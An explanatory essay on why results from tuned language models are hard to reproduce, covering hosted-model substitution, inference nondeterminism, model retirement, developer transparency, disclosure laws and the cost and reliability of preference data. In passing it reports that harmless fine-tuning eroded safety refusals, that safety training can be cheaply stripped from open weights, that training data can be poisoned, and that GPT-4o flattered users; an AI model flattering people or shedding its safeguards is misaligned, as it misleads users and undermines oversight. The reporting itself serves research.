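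With an open-weight model, outsiders can at least check whether a hosted copy matches the original. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for 31 hosted copies of four Llama models. They collected answers to the same prompts from Meta's released weights ($P$) and from the hosting company ($Q$), then calculated

$$\text{distance}=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

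Each $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions hold the same character. Suppose two answers from the released weights match at 10% of positions on average, two answers from the company match at 14%, and an answer from each source match at 10.5%. The distance is then $0.10+0.14-2\times0.105=0.03$. If both sources run the same model, answers match as often across the two samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. The researchers counted a copy as different only if the distance was larger than chance would normally produce.

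Eleven of the 31 copies differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's copies failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the output. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose copies passed every test. The paper says that he did the work at Stanford and that no provider saw the results before publication.)

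The test can detect a difference but can't identify its cause. A company may have stored the weights at lower precision to save money, added a hidden watermark to the text, or fine-tuned the model. The test could detect fine-tuning after a single pass over 1,000 examples. A closed model has no released weights, so an outsider can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

Some researchers may not have used the model they named. Many researchers work in countries where OpenAI and other companies don't sell access, and some of them buy it from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers and tested three of them closely. Of 24 supposed models, 11 failed a check that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and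 about 37% through all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that unstable service can also lower a score, so such a gap does not prove that the reseller substituted another model.

### Identical requests, different answers

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical answers. Horace He reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) that he sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

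The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. The rounding in one person's request therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

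The errors are tiny, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight had "New York City", and more differences followed.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the technique to SGLang, a widely available program for running models, but only the server's operator can turn it on.

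Post-training makes results easier to repeat in one respect, since tuned models' answers vary less in meaning than those of base models.

### Safety scores after harmless fine-tuning

Random variation can also distort comparisons between models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary questions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed anything about safety. They trained five copies of each model on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. They then measured the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that each copy fulfilled.

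Every fine-tuned model was less safe than its starting point, but the size of the drop varied. In the most extreme case, copies of the same Llama model fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Someone who trained one copy with a new safety method and one without could easily mistake a gap like that for an effect of the method.

Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request for racist abuse on one try and complied on another.

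The content of the training data mattered more than fine-tuning itself. Llama lost far less of its safety when it was trained on its own answers to the same questions. The study used supervised fine-tuning on models that had already been through post-training, so it shows how fragile earlier safety training can be but doesn't measure preference tuning.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave the opposite result, with GPT-4o mini fulfilling fewer unsafe requests after training on the same data. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added its own safety measures, either during fine-tuning or when the model answered. The service's log showed that it checked each model against OpenAI's usage policies before releasing it. The researchers call such steps responsible but conclude that they can't say much about the direct effect of fine-tuning on this model, because they couldn't separate it from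 the effect of any measures OpenAI had added.

The closed service also hindered the research because OpenAI didn't disclose the training method and kept only the last three checkpoints. Partway through, OpenAI flagged the account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten test questions about political persuasion, so the researchers dropped those questions, leaving 430. They also found that the fine-tuned model refused more often than the original but sometimes gave more toxic answers when it did comply.

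### Retired versions

Once a company shuts down a model version, nobody outside it can repeat experiments that used that version. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018 and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the companies had marked for retirement at least one version used in 71.6% of those papers, and had shut down at least one used in 34.3%. For 1,348 papers, they had shut down every such model the paper used.

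These figures are approximate because only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact version. The researchers used the retirement date of the whole family, such as GPT-4, for most of the others and could assign no date to more than a quarter of them. Without the version name, a later reader also can't tell which model produced the result.

Hosted models can become unavailable within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that of 15 models named in a study that finished its measurements by June 11, ten were no longer available on August 17. In medicine, a review cited in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted more than 4,600 studies of language models in under four years, and about two-thirds of the models evaluated were OpenAI's. A hospital deciding whether to rely on such a study may find that the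 model used in the study is no longer available.

Model retirement is only one reason results are hard to repeat. Dong and colleagues cite research in which none of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. But *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which covers software engineering research, concludes that such studies have largely the same problems as other empirical work in the field.

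### What helps

Requesting a dated version of a model protects a study from unannounced retuning for as long as the company keeps that version running. It doesn't remove random variation between answers, and it doesn't help anyone studying the ChatGPT website, where the company controls the hidden instructions.

Archived outputs outlast access to a hosted model. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the models' answers, and the critics used them to show that GPT-4 had listed the factors to check without checking them. But the critics also needed answers about composite numbers, which weren't in the archive. They could get those answers only because both versions were still running.

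Repeated sampling shows how much of a change could be due to chance. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, where any difference must be noise, and stating how large a change the test could have missed. In his example, the rate of bad answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers from each version, that is four bad answers against nine, which could easily be luck. Even a large enough sample can show only that something changed, not what changed.

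Open weights solve more of these problems, because researchers can keep their own copy, control the instructions and settings, and rerun the test years later. They still can't use that copy to study ChatGPT or Claude, and the developer may have kept the training data secret. The median open-weight model in the papers that Dong and colleagues examined had 8 billion parameters, and small models can respond differently to tuning than large ones. Most people can't run a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, so they have to use a hosted copy again. But they can check that copy against Meta's weights if someone with enough hardware has published a sample of the original's answers.

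## What developers disclose about tuning

Open weights don't show how the developer tuned a model. Outsiders can't trace a fault to one training stage, or repeat the tuning, without information that only the developer has.

Each year, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) audits how much companies publish about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models as of May 2025. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. A company gets a point for disclosing the information, whatever it shows, so a developer that reports paying its raters badly gets the same point as one that reports paying them well. The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI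 each got 14.

### Why the average fell

The average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but that drop overstates how much companies changed their conduct, because Wan and colleagues also changed the questions. They kept nine of the old ones, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they made several stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically worked on in post-training.

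The group of companies changed as well. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the drop in the overall average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% the year before. That probably lowered the scores too, because a company that fills in its own report can reveal unpublished information that researchers can't find on its website.

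Some companies did become more secretive, including about tuning. In 2023, Meta's researchers complained that other companies' tuning was opaque, and Meta had the top score, 54, in the first edition. By 2025 its score had fallen to 31, four points below OpenAI's. (In one place the paper gives Meta 28 and Anthropic 43, but its average matches totals of 31 and 46.) Meta had earned points for disclosing its instructions for creating data, its training stages and the purpose of each stage. It lost all three with Llama 4, for which it published no technical report.

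No newer edition seems to have come out by early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the journal version of the same audit.

### What companies disclosed about post-training

Several of the 100 questions bear on tuning, though none of them isolates preference tuning.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Abilities the developer worked on in post-training | 7 |
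| Safety measures added in post-training | 8 |
| Which risk each measure addresses | 5 |
| How well the measures work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
| Code and prompts for repeating that test | 0 |
| All training stages and their objectives | about half |
| Other models that this one derives from | 7 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 (IBM) |

Most companies listed the safety measures they had added, but few published evidence that the measures work, and none gave outsiders a way to check.

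Three questions cover newly collected human data: where it came from, what instructions the workers received, and how much they earned, in which countries and with what protections. Reports on individual companies show that the leading developers disclosed little. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's o3 no points on any of the three questions. OpenAI wrote only that its training data included information from "human trainers and researchers". It also received no points for its description of the training stages, which referred to a blog post about using ten times more computing power for reinforcement learning. In 2022, OpenAI had published the number of contractors, the number of prompts at each stage and the form of the comparisons.

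Anthropic was slightly more open. It listed "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources in the system card it published with Claude 4. It has also disclosed that these workers do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* still gives it no points on the three questions. Anthropic had published rater instructions with its earlier RLHF research, but the scorers couldn't tell whether it still used them. It had also published wellbeing standards for its vendors, but no pay rates.

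IBM got all three points, but its case shows a limit of the audit. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM reported that it had acquired no new human data, so it had no instructions or pay to disclose. It used other language models to write its data for SFT and reinforcement learning, and named them. They included Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, made by Mistral, a company that scored zero on all 34 questions about how it built its own leading model. Any human preferences that shaped Mixtral's answers may therefore have passed into IBM's model without documentation, even though IBM answered every question properly.

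The questions about instructions and pay apply only to new human data, so a developer can also avoid them by downloading or licensing an existing set of comparisons.

Companies still publish summaries of finished models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), last updated in October, summarizes each Claude model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Information about the human work behind a model tends to come out by accident. The figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers eleven months and comes from a disclosure about safeguards in an Anthropic risk report of August 2026. It is a rare indication of how much a leading company relies on contractors, but one chat isn't necessarily one preference comparison.

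### What a rebuild would need

The index covers only part of what someone would need to repeat a company's preference tuning.

| Needed for a rebuild | What the index asks for |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Where to get public and third-party data; nothing for data made in-house |
| Rater instructions | Instructions for the five largest sources of new human data |
| Reward models | No question |
| Stage order | All stages and their objectives |
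| Hyperparameters (settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate) | No separate question; the released code need not match the code used internally |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No question |

A company could therefore earn all 100 points without releasing a single in-house comparison, reward model or intermediate checkpoint. A low score is still good evidence of secrecy, since a developer that won't name its training stages is unlikely to release its reward model, but a high score is much weaker evidence that anyone could repeat the tuning.

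The total score can also be misleading, because it combines tuning with usage policies, energy use and many other subjects. Amazon outscored DeepSeek by 39 to 32 overall, but DeepSeek got 75% on the questions about the model itself, such as its size, architecture and parent models, while Amazon got 0%. A researcher trying to rebuild a tuned model would learn more from DeepSeek, whose papers describe its training stages at length.

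Companies that release weights disclose more on average, but not reliably. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

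Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) set a standard closer to what researchers need to rebuild a model in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. They count a model's data as open only if the developer publishes all or most of the data from every training stage, including preference pairs and the data used to train reward models. An open pipeline must include the post-training code. But they treat hyperparameters and intermediate checkpoints as optional, because developers haven't agreed on what an open pipeline should contain. A model that meets this definition may therefore lack the checkpoints researchers need to separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT.

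### Published rules of behavior

Developers are much more open about how they want a model to behave than about how they acquired their data. The 13 companies averaged 67% on the index's questions about behavior policy and 31% on those about data acquisition.

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. The document sets out whose instructions a model should prioritize when they conflict, and illustrates its rules with better and worse answers to sample requests. OpenAI said it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who create RLHF data, and that it had based parts of the Spec on documents already used for that purpose. The Spec therefore gives outsiders some idea of what labelers were supposed to prefer, but it doesn't include the instructions they received or the weight OpenAI gives their judgments when they conflict with other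 rewards.

In 2022 Anthropic had a model compare answers using a short list of written principles. In January 2026 it published a much longer document, called a constitution, that explains the values and priorities it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says Claude uses this constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, but the company has not published the rankings or disclosed what share of the training they make up.

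Microsoft disclosed its plans before applying them. *THE Journal* reported in September 2026 that the company had drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task. Microsoft had yet to use the draft in training, so it describes the company's intentions rather than any existing model.

Published rules help outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate choice. For example, anyone who read OpenAI's rules could see that GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 broke them. But they could not have learned from the rules about the change in rewards that OpenAI later blamed for the flattery.

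### What the law requires

By late 2026, three laws required some disclosure about how developers train large models. The table shows how far each requirement reaches preference data.

| Requirement | Does it cover preference data? | Who can see the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes, as part of the training process and data | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Yes, but only in broad categories | Everyone |
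| California's AB 2013 | Apparently, as data for fine-tuning | Everyone |
| California's SB 53 | No | Everyone, apart from redactions and confidential reports to the state |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Penalties became possible on August 2, 2026. Developers must document the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimize, and the type, origin and amount of data. For models the Act classes as a systemic risk, they must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

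This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring an account of preference tuning. But developers hand the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only on request, and officials must protect trade secrets in it. Businesses that build on a model get a more limited version. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

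The public gets a summary of the training data, written to the AI Office's template. The template covers every training stage, including alignment and fine-tuning, but asks for kinds of data and main sources. A developer doesn't have to publish individual comparisons or its instructions to raters. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise scores in later editions of the index, whose questions they matched to the template. (One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act.)

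California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train any generative AI system they offer in the state. The law counts fine-tuning as training. The summary must state who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, what types of labels they have and whether the developer bought or licensed them. These requirements seem to fit preference comparisons well, since the rater's choice is a label. But an accurate summary can still be too general to help anyone repeat the work.

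SB 53 took effect at the same time and deals with catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. They must publish a report when they release such a model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, from which they may remove trade secrets. The law does not require developers to describe their preference data.

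Even if developers fully complied with all three laws, outsiders would be unable to rebuild a tuned model. Regulators could learn a good deal about how a company tunes its models, but independent researchers would mostly learn what kinds of data it used.

### Reasons for secrecy and the replies

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. On 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons for some of its refusals. It argued, for example, that competitors could combine its computing figures with other details to work out its methods.

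Companies have a strong competitive reason to keep the comparisons themselves secret, because they are expensive to collect and a rival could copy them for free. The reason is weaker for the number of comparisons or the order of the tuning stages. OpenAI published both details in 2022 and Meta did in 2023, and DeepSeek still describes its stages. IBM and Writer, which have high transparency scores, disclose far more and have stayed in business. But both sell mainly to other companies, which have their own reasons to ask about a model's origins, and neither competes with OpenAI or Anthropic for the most capable model, so their example doesn't show how much openness would hurt a leading lab.

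Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely transparent". Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that companies start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, since they already know the figure. Developers could just as quickly publish the number of preference comparisons they used in tuning and the countries where their raters work.

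Another concern is misuse. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich reviewed research on attacks and concluded that access to a model's weights helps attackers most, but that access to its data and pipeline can help them too. Google also warned that details about training data could help people poison it by planting harmful material where a developer will collect it. Preference data carries a further risk because it contains answers that raters rejected as dangerous.

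These risks justify withholding some of the data, but not all information about tuning. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the safety training. But a company that keeps its weights on its own servers could still publish the order of its tuning stages and most of its rater instructions. Zingg and colleagues recommend judging weights, data and pipeline separately, without endorsing any one level of openness. They add that defenders can use the same information to improve a model, though nobody yet has a cheap and robust way to fix the weaknesses defenders find.

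Privacy is a good reason to withhold some records. Zingg and colleagues mention human-annotated data as an ethical difficulty for open developers. A rater's choices on hundreds of political or moral questions could reveal that person's views, and a user's thumbs-down may be attached to a private conversation. Neither concern applies to the instructions given to raters, their average pay or the rate at which they agree. Companies can ask raters for permission before they start, and Anthropic has made comparisons public, so at least some of this data can be released.

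Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose their data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Zingg and colleagues add that published data is easier to search for protected or personal material. These concerns apply mostly to text copied from the internet. Preference comparisons consist largely of model-written answers, so the copyright risk is probably smaller, although the prompts may still contain personal information.

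Zingg and colleagues also doubt that publishing a model's weights and training data achieves as much as supporters hope. Users of open-source software can read the code to check what it does and rebuild the program from it, but users of a language model can't do the same. Training doesn't give identical results twice, few organizations could afford to repeat it, and a handful of poisoned documents can be very hard to find in a vast dataset. Users therefore still have to trust that the published weights came from the published data.

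That is a serious objection to treating openness as proof of honesty. It matters less to a researcher studying why a model flatters people, because the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning can reveal a lot even without such proof. Tuning should be easier to verify than pretraining, because it normally uses far less data. Zingg and colleagues list partial retraining as an approximate check. They also describe attested training, in which protected hardware certifies which code ran on which data. So far researchers have shown attested training to be practical only for small models and for fine-tuning, and users would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

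## What preference data cost and why they transfer poorly

A group that knew every step of a company's tuning would still need preference comparisons to train on. It could collect its own, which is expensive, or reuse someone else's, which may not suit its model. Meta's data collection for Llama 2-Chat is the best-documented example from a large company, though the figures are more than three years old.

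### What Meta collected

Meta began with example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Results improved when Touvron and colleagues dropped millions of examples from outside datasets, many of which lacked quality and variety, and instead used 27,540 examples written by vendors' annotators. When they checked 180 of these against the fine-tuned model's answers, the model's were often just as good, so Meta moved more of its annotation effort to preference comparisons.

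For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and chose one. The annotator also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, about 8.5 times as many as in Anthropic's public dataset. The first batch had 5,561 and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they became faster with practice. The work also got harder, as the average conversation grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens.

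Meta didn't publish what it paid for its preference data. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at $1 to more than $10. At those prices, Meta's collection would cost from about $1.4 million to more than $14 million.

Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 steps, and each step on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, for a total of 18 to 37 hours. That excludes the repeated rounds of rejection sampling, but it suggests that a well-equipped outside group would have found the annotation harder to match than the PPO run.

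### Why Meta needed fresh comparisons

A reward model learns only about differences that appear in its training data. Suppose an early chat model rambles, and annotators keep choosing the shorter answer. After a few rounds of tuning, all the answers are short, and the better one usually has fewer factual errors. The old comparisons contain little information about factual accuracy, and a reward model trained on them may keep rewarding brevity.

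Meta used on-policy comparisons to avoid this problem. Touvron and colleagues also checked their reward models against a more general one trained on public data and found no sign that the scores were diverging. They suggest that the regular updates may have prevented this, but they didn't run a version without updates.

Older comparisons from other models can still be useful. Meta mixed public datasets into its reward models' training data and saw no harm. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert cites research showing that on-policy data are particularly important for RLHF, but adds that the need for them "is not well documented". Much of the evidence comes from companies reporting that repeated rounds worked for them.

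Meta also tested how well other judges could predict its annotators' choices. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons that each judge got right, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Meta's helpfulness pairs | Meta's safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL (public reward model) | 52.8% | 43.8% |
| Open Assistant (public reward model) | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
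| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |

The public reward models did much better on other datasets than on Meta's. SteamSHP-XL scored 75.7% on a Stanford dataset of forum users' preferences, and Open Assistant scored about 68% on Anthropic's comparisons. On Meta's data their accuracy was close to chance, and on the safety pairs SteamSHP-XL more often gave the higher score to the answer that annotators had rejected.

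Unfamiliar answers are only one possible reason for the poor transfer. Both public reward models were much smaller than Meta's largest, and their training data came from people applying other standards. GPT-4 was capable enough, but Meta asked it to choose the best answer without giving it the annotators' guidelines. Meta's own safety reward model scored only 56.2% on helpfulness pairs. Part of the problem is therefore that the definition of a better answer varies, which would matter even if the answers themselves never changed.

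### Why the best scores are so low

The model scored only 64% after training on more than a million comparisons. Most of its errors were on pairs that annotators also found hard to separate.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
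| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The safety average is so low that more than half of the safety pairs must have been in the two closest categories. Close pairs also became much more common from batch to batch, because a better chat model more often produced two good answers. A developer who collects on-policy data therefore tends to learn less from each comparison as the model improves.

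Random labeling mistakes do little harm when two answers are close in quality, but tuning can amplify a consistent bias, such as favoring the longer of two equally good answers.

Meta also trained its reward models on the strength of each preference. It added a margin $m$ to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m).$$

In one version, the margin $m$ was 1 for a significantly better answer and 0 for a negligibly better one. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the scores further apart. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest helpfulness pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall. But a group that reuses a dataset recording only which answer won can't try this method.

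### Buying comparisons in 2026

Most developers buy comparisons from vendors such as Scale AI. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers a batch each week for six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer usually has to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Ideally, the data visibly improve the model by week four or five. An inexperienced team may see no improvement and must then keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in.

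Preference data is also hard to obtain because vendors have a limited number of good annotators and tend to favor large budgets and famous customers. Buyers have to book work on math or code weeks ahead, so a team that decides to wait for a better checkpoint can't simply postpone the delivery. Lambert also describes vendors who supplied what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model.

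Standard contracts for preference data often forbid the buyer from releasing the data, so a developer that wants to publish its comparisons must negotiate that right in advance. Instructions to annotators rarely become public either. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, and he has put a recovered copy online.

Lambert writes in the textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. According to the lecture, "very few" do. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest, according to both sources.

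### HelpSteer3-Preference

The newest of these datasets, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 comparisons, which anyone may use commercially. The researchers recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions through Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently and gave a short reason. NVIDIA also published the annotation guidelines.

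It is much smaller than Meta's collection, and it can't replace the safety half of that collection because NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers. Its answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so they are off-policy for any model tuned today.

The comparisons were still useful. NVIDIA trained a reward model on the English ones and used it to tune Llama 3.3 70B, although none of the 17 models was a Llama. Tuning raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. A 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 79.3. This is good evidence that comparisons can transfer between model families. But AI judges graded the answers, and nobody repeated the experiment with fresh comparisons of Llama's own answers, which might have worked even better.

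The same experiments show that preference data are hard to combine. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer often differs from the right one by a small error.

| Reward model's training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English comparisons | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual comparisons | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Both together | 78.5% | 68.9% | not reported |

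Training a reward model on the English and multilingual data together gave a worse model than training on either part alone. One reason seems to be that the two parts reflect different preferences about answer length. Both specialized models preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one.

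The multilingual model was less influenced by style, yet tuning against it improved Llama far less than tuning against the English model did. This may be because the AI judges on Arena Hard, like the English model, give long answers higher scores. A developer can't choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public test alone.

The annotation guidelines also affected how well the data transferred. NVIDIA told programming annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming questions, where only correctness counts.

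### Who the raters are and how often they disagree

Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They calculated this after keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. The figure therefore measures how consistent the published dataset is, not how much people agree.

Raters agree much less in unfiltered data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and an earlier HelpSteer collection with the disputed pairs restored. Agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer, whereas NVIDIA reports 0.88 for a filtered version of HelpSteer with a different rating scale. Raters favored opposite answers, at least one of them strongly, on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer pairs.

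The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. Length played a part in about 40% of them. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Vague prompts, formatting and taste were other common causes. Factual errors or broken output contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer, so better quality control would not remove most of the disagreement.

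Ordinary reward models don't learn to recognize when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favored one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where everyone agreed, even when trained on every vote instead of the majority choice. A language model tuned on these rewards would learn one group's taste as if everyone shared it. Reward models that predicted a range of possible rewards for each answer identified the disputed pairs better.

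Hiring a different kind of rater also changes the data. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The rate is probably higher across the whole dataset, since the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all pairs.

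These reversals largely cancel out in averages, and both groups ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. But Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the reversals won't necessarily cancel out in the same way, though Jha didn't train one to test this.

Preferences also vary with where raters live. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 models about subjects they chose, often values or controversies. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. In the sample meant to represent the United States, the most popular model was the favorite in 45% of the conversations in which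 it appeared. Participants usually chose among four models, so chance would give 25%.

PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which came to about £16,000 in total. That is cheap compared with a vendor's contract, though it excludes the researchers' time and the recruitment platform's fees. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated, so they were not representative of the world's population.

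A group that repeats someone else's data collection therefore needs to match the raters and filtering rules as well as the prompts and instructions. Touvron and colleagues noticed that example answers from different vendors led to markedly different models. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI tended to give strong verdicts, while those from the company Translated tended to give hedged ones, though the two groups also worked on different prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that the same person may also judge differently under different working conditions. It proposes a way to check for this effect but doesn't measure it.

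*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing raters who resemble the intended users and publishing every individual vote. Publishing the votes costs little for a developer that owns its data, and it would let others apply their own filters. Zhang and colleagues could do their study only because the datasets' creators supplied individual votes.

### AI feedback as a substitute

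A comparison by a leading AI model costs less than one cent, according to Lambert. At that price, labeling as many pairs as Meta did would cost under $14,000. The low price has made preference tuning affordable for many groups that could never have hired annotators, and Lambert recommends that newcomers start with it.

His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. This seems to understate human bias, given how often raters prefer agreeable answers. His description of AI feedback fits the evidence better. *TaP* (2025) found that AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, much more often than the human annotators did. But if they all favor the same kind of answer for the same bad reason, collecting more of their votes won't correct the bias.

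AI judges tend to prefer their own answers and those of models trained to write like them. Wang and colleagues point out that this bias affects public datasets labeled by GPT-4, and that OpenAI's terms can also restrict commercial use of those datasets. Jha tested three open-weight judges, and all three agreed more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The judges' verdicts also depended on details that should be irrelevant. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, it gave the same verdict just 47% of the time.

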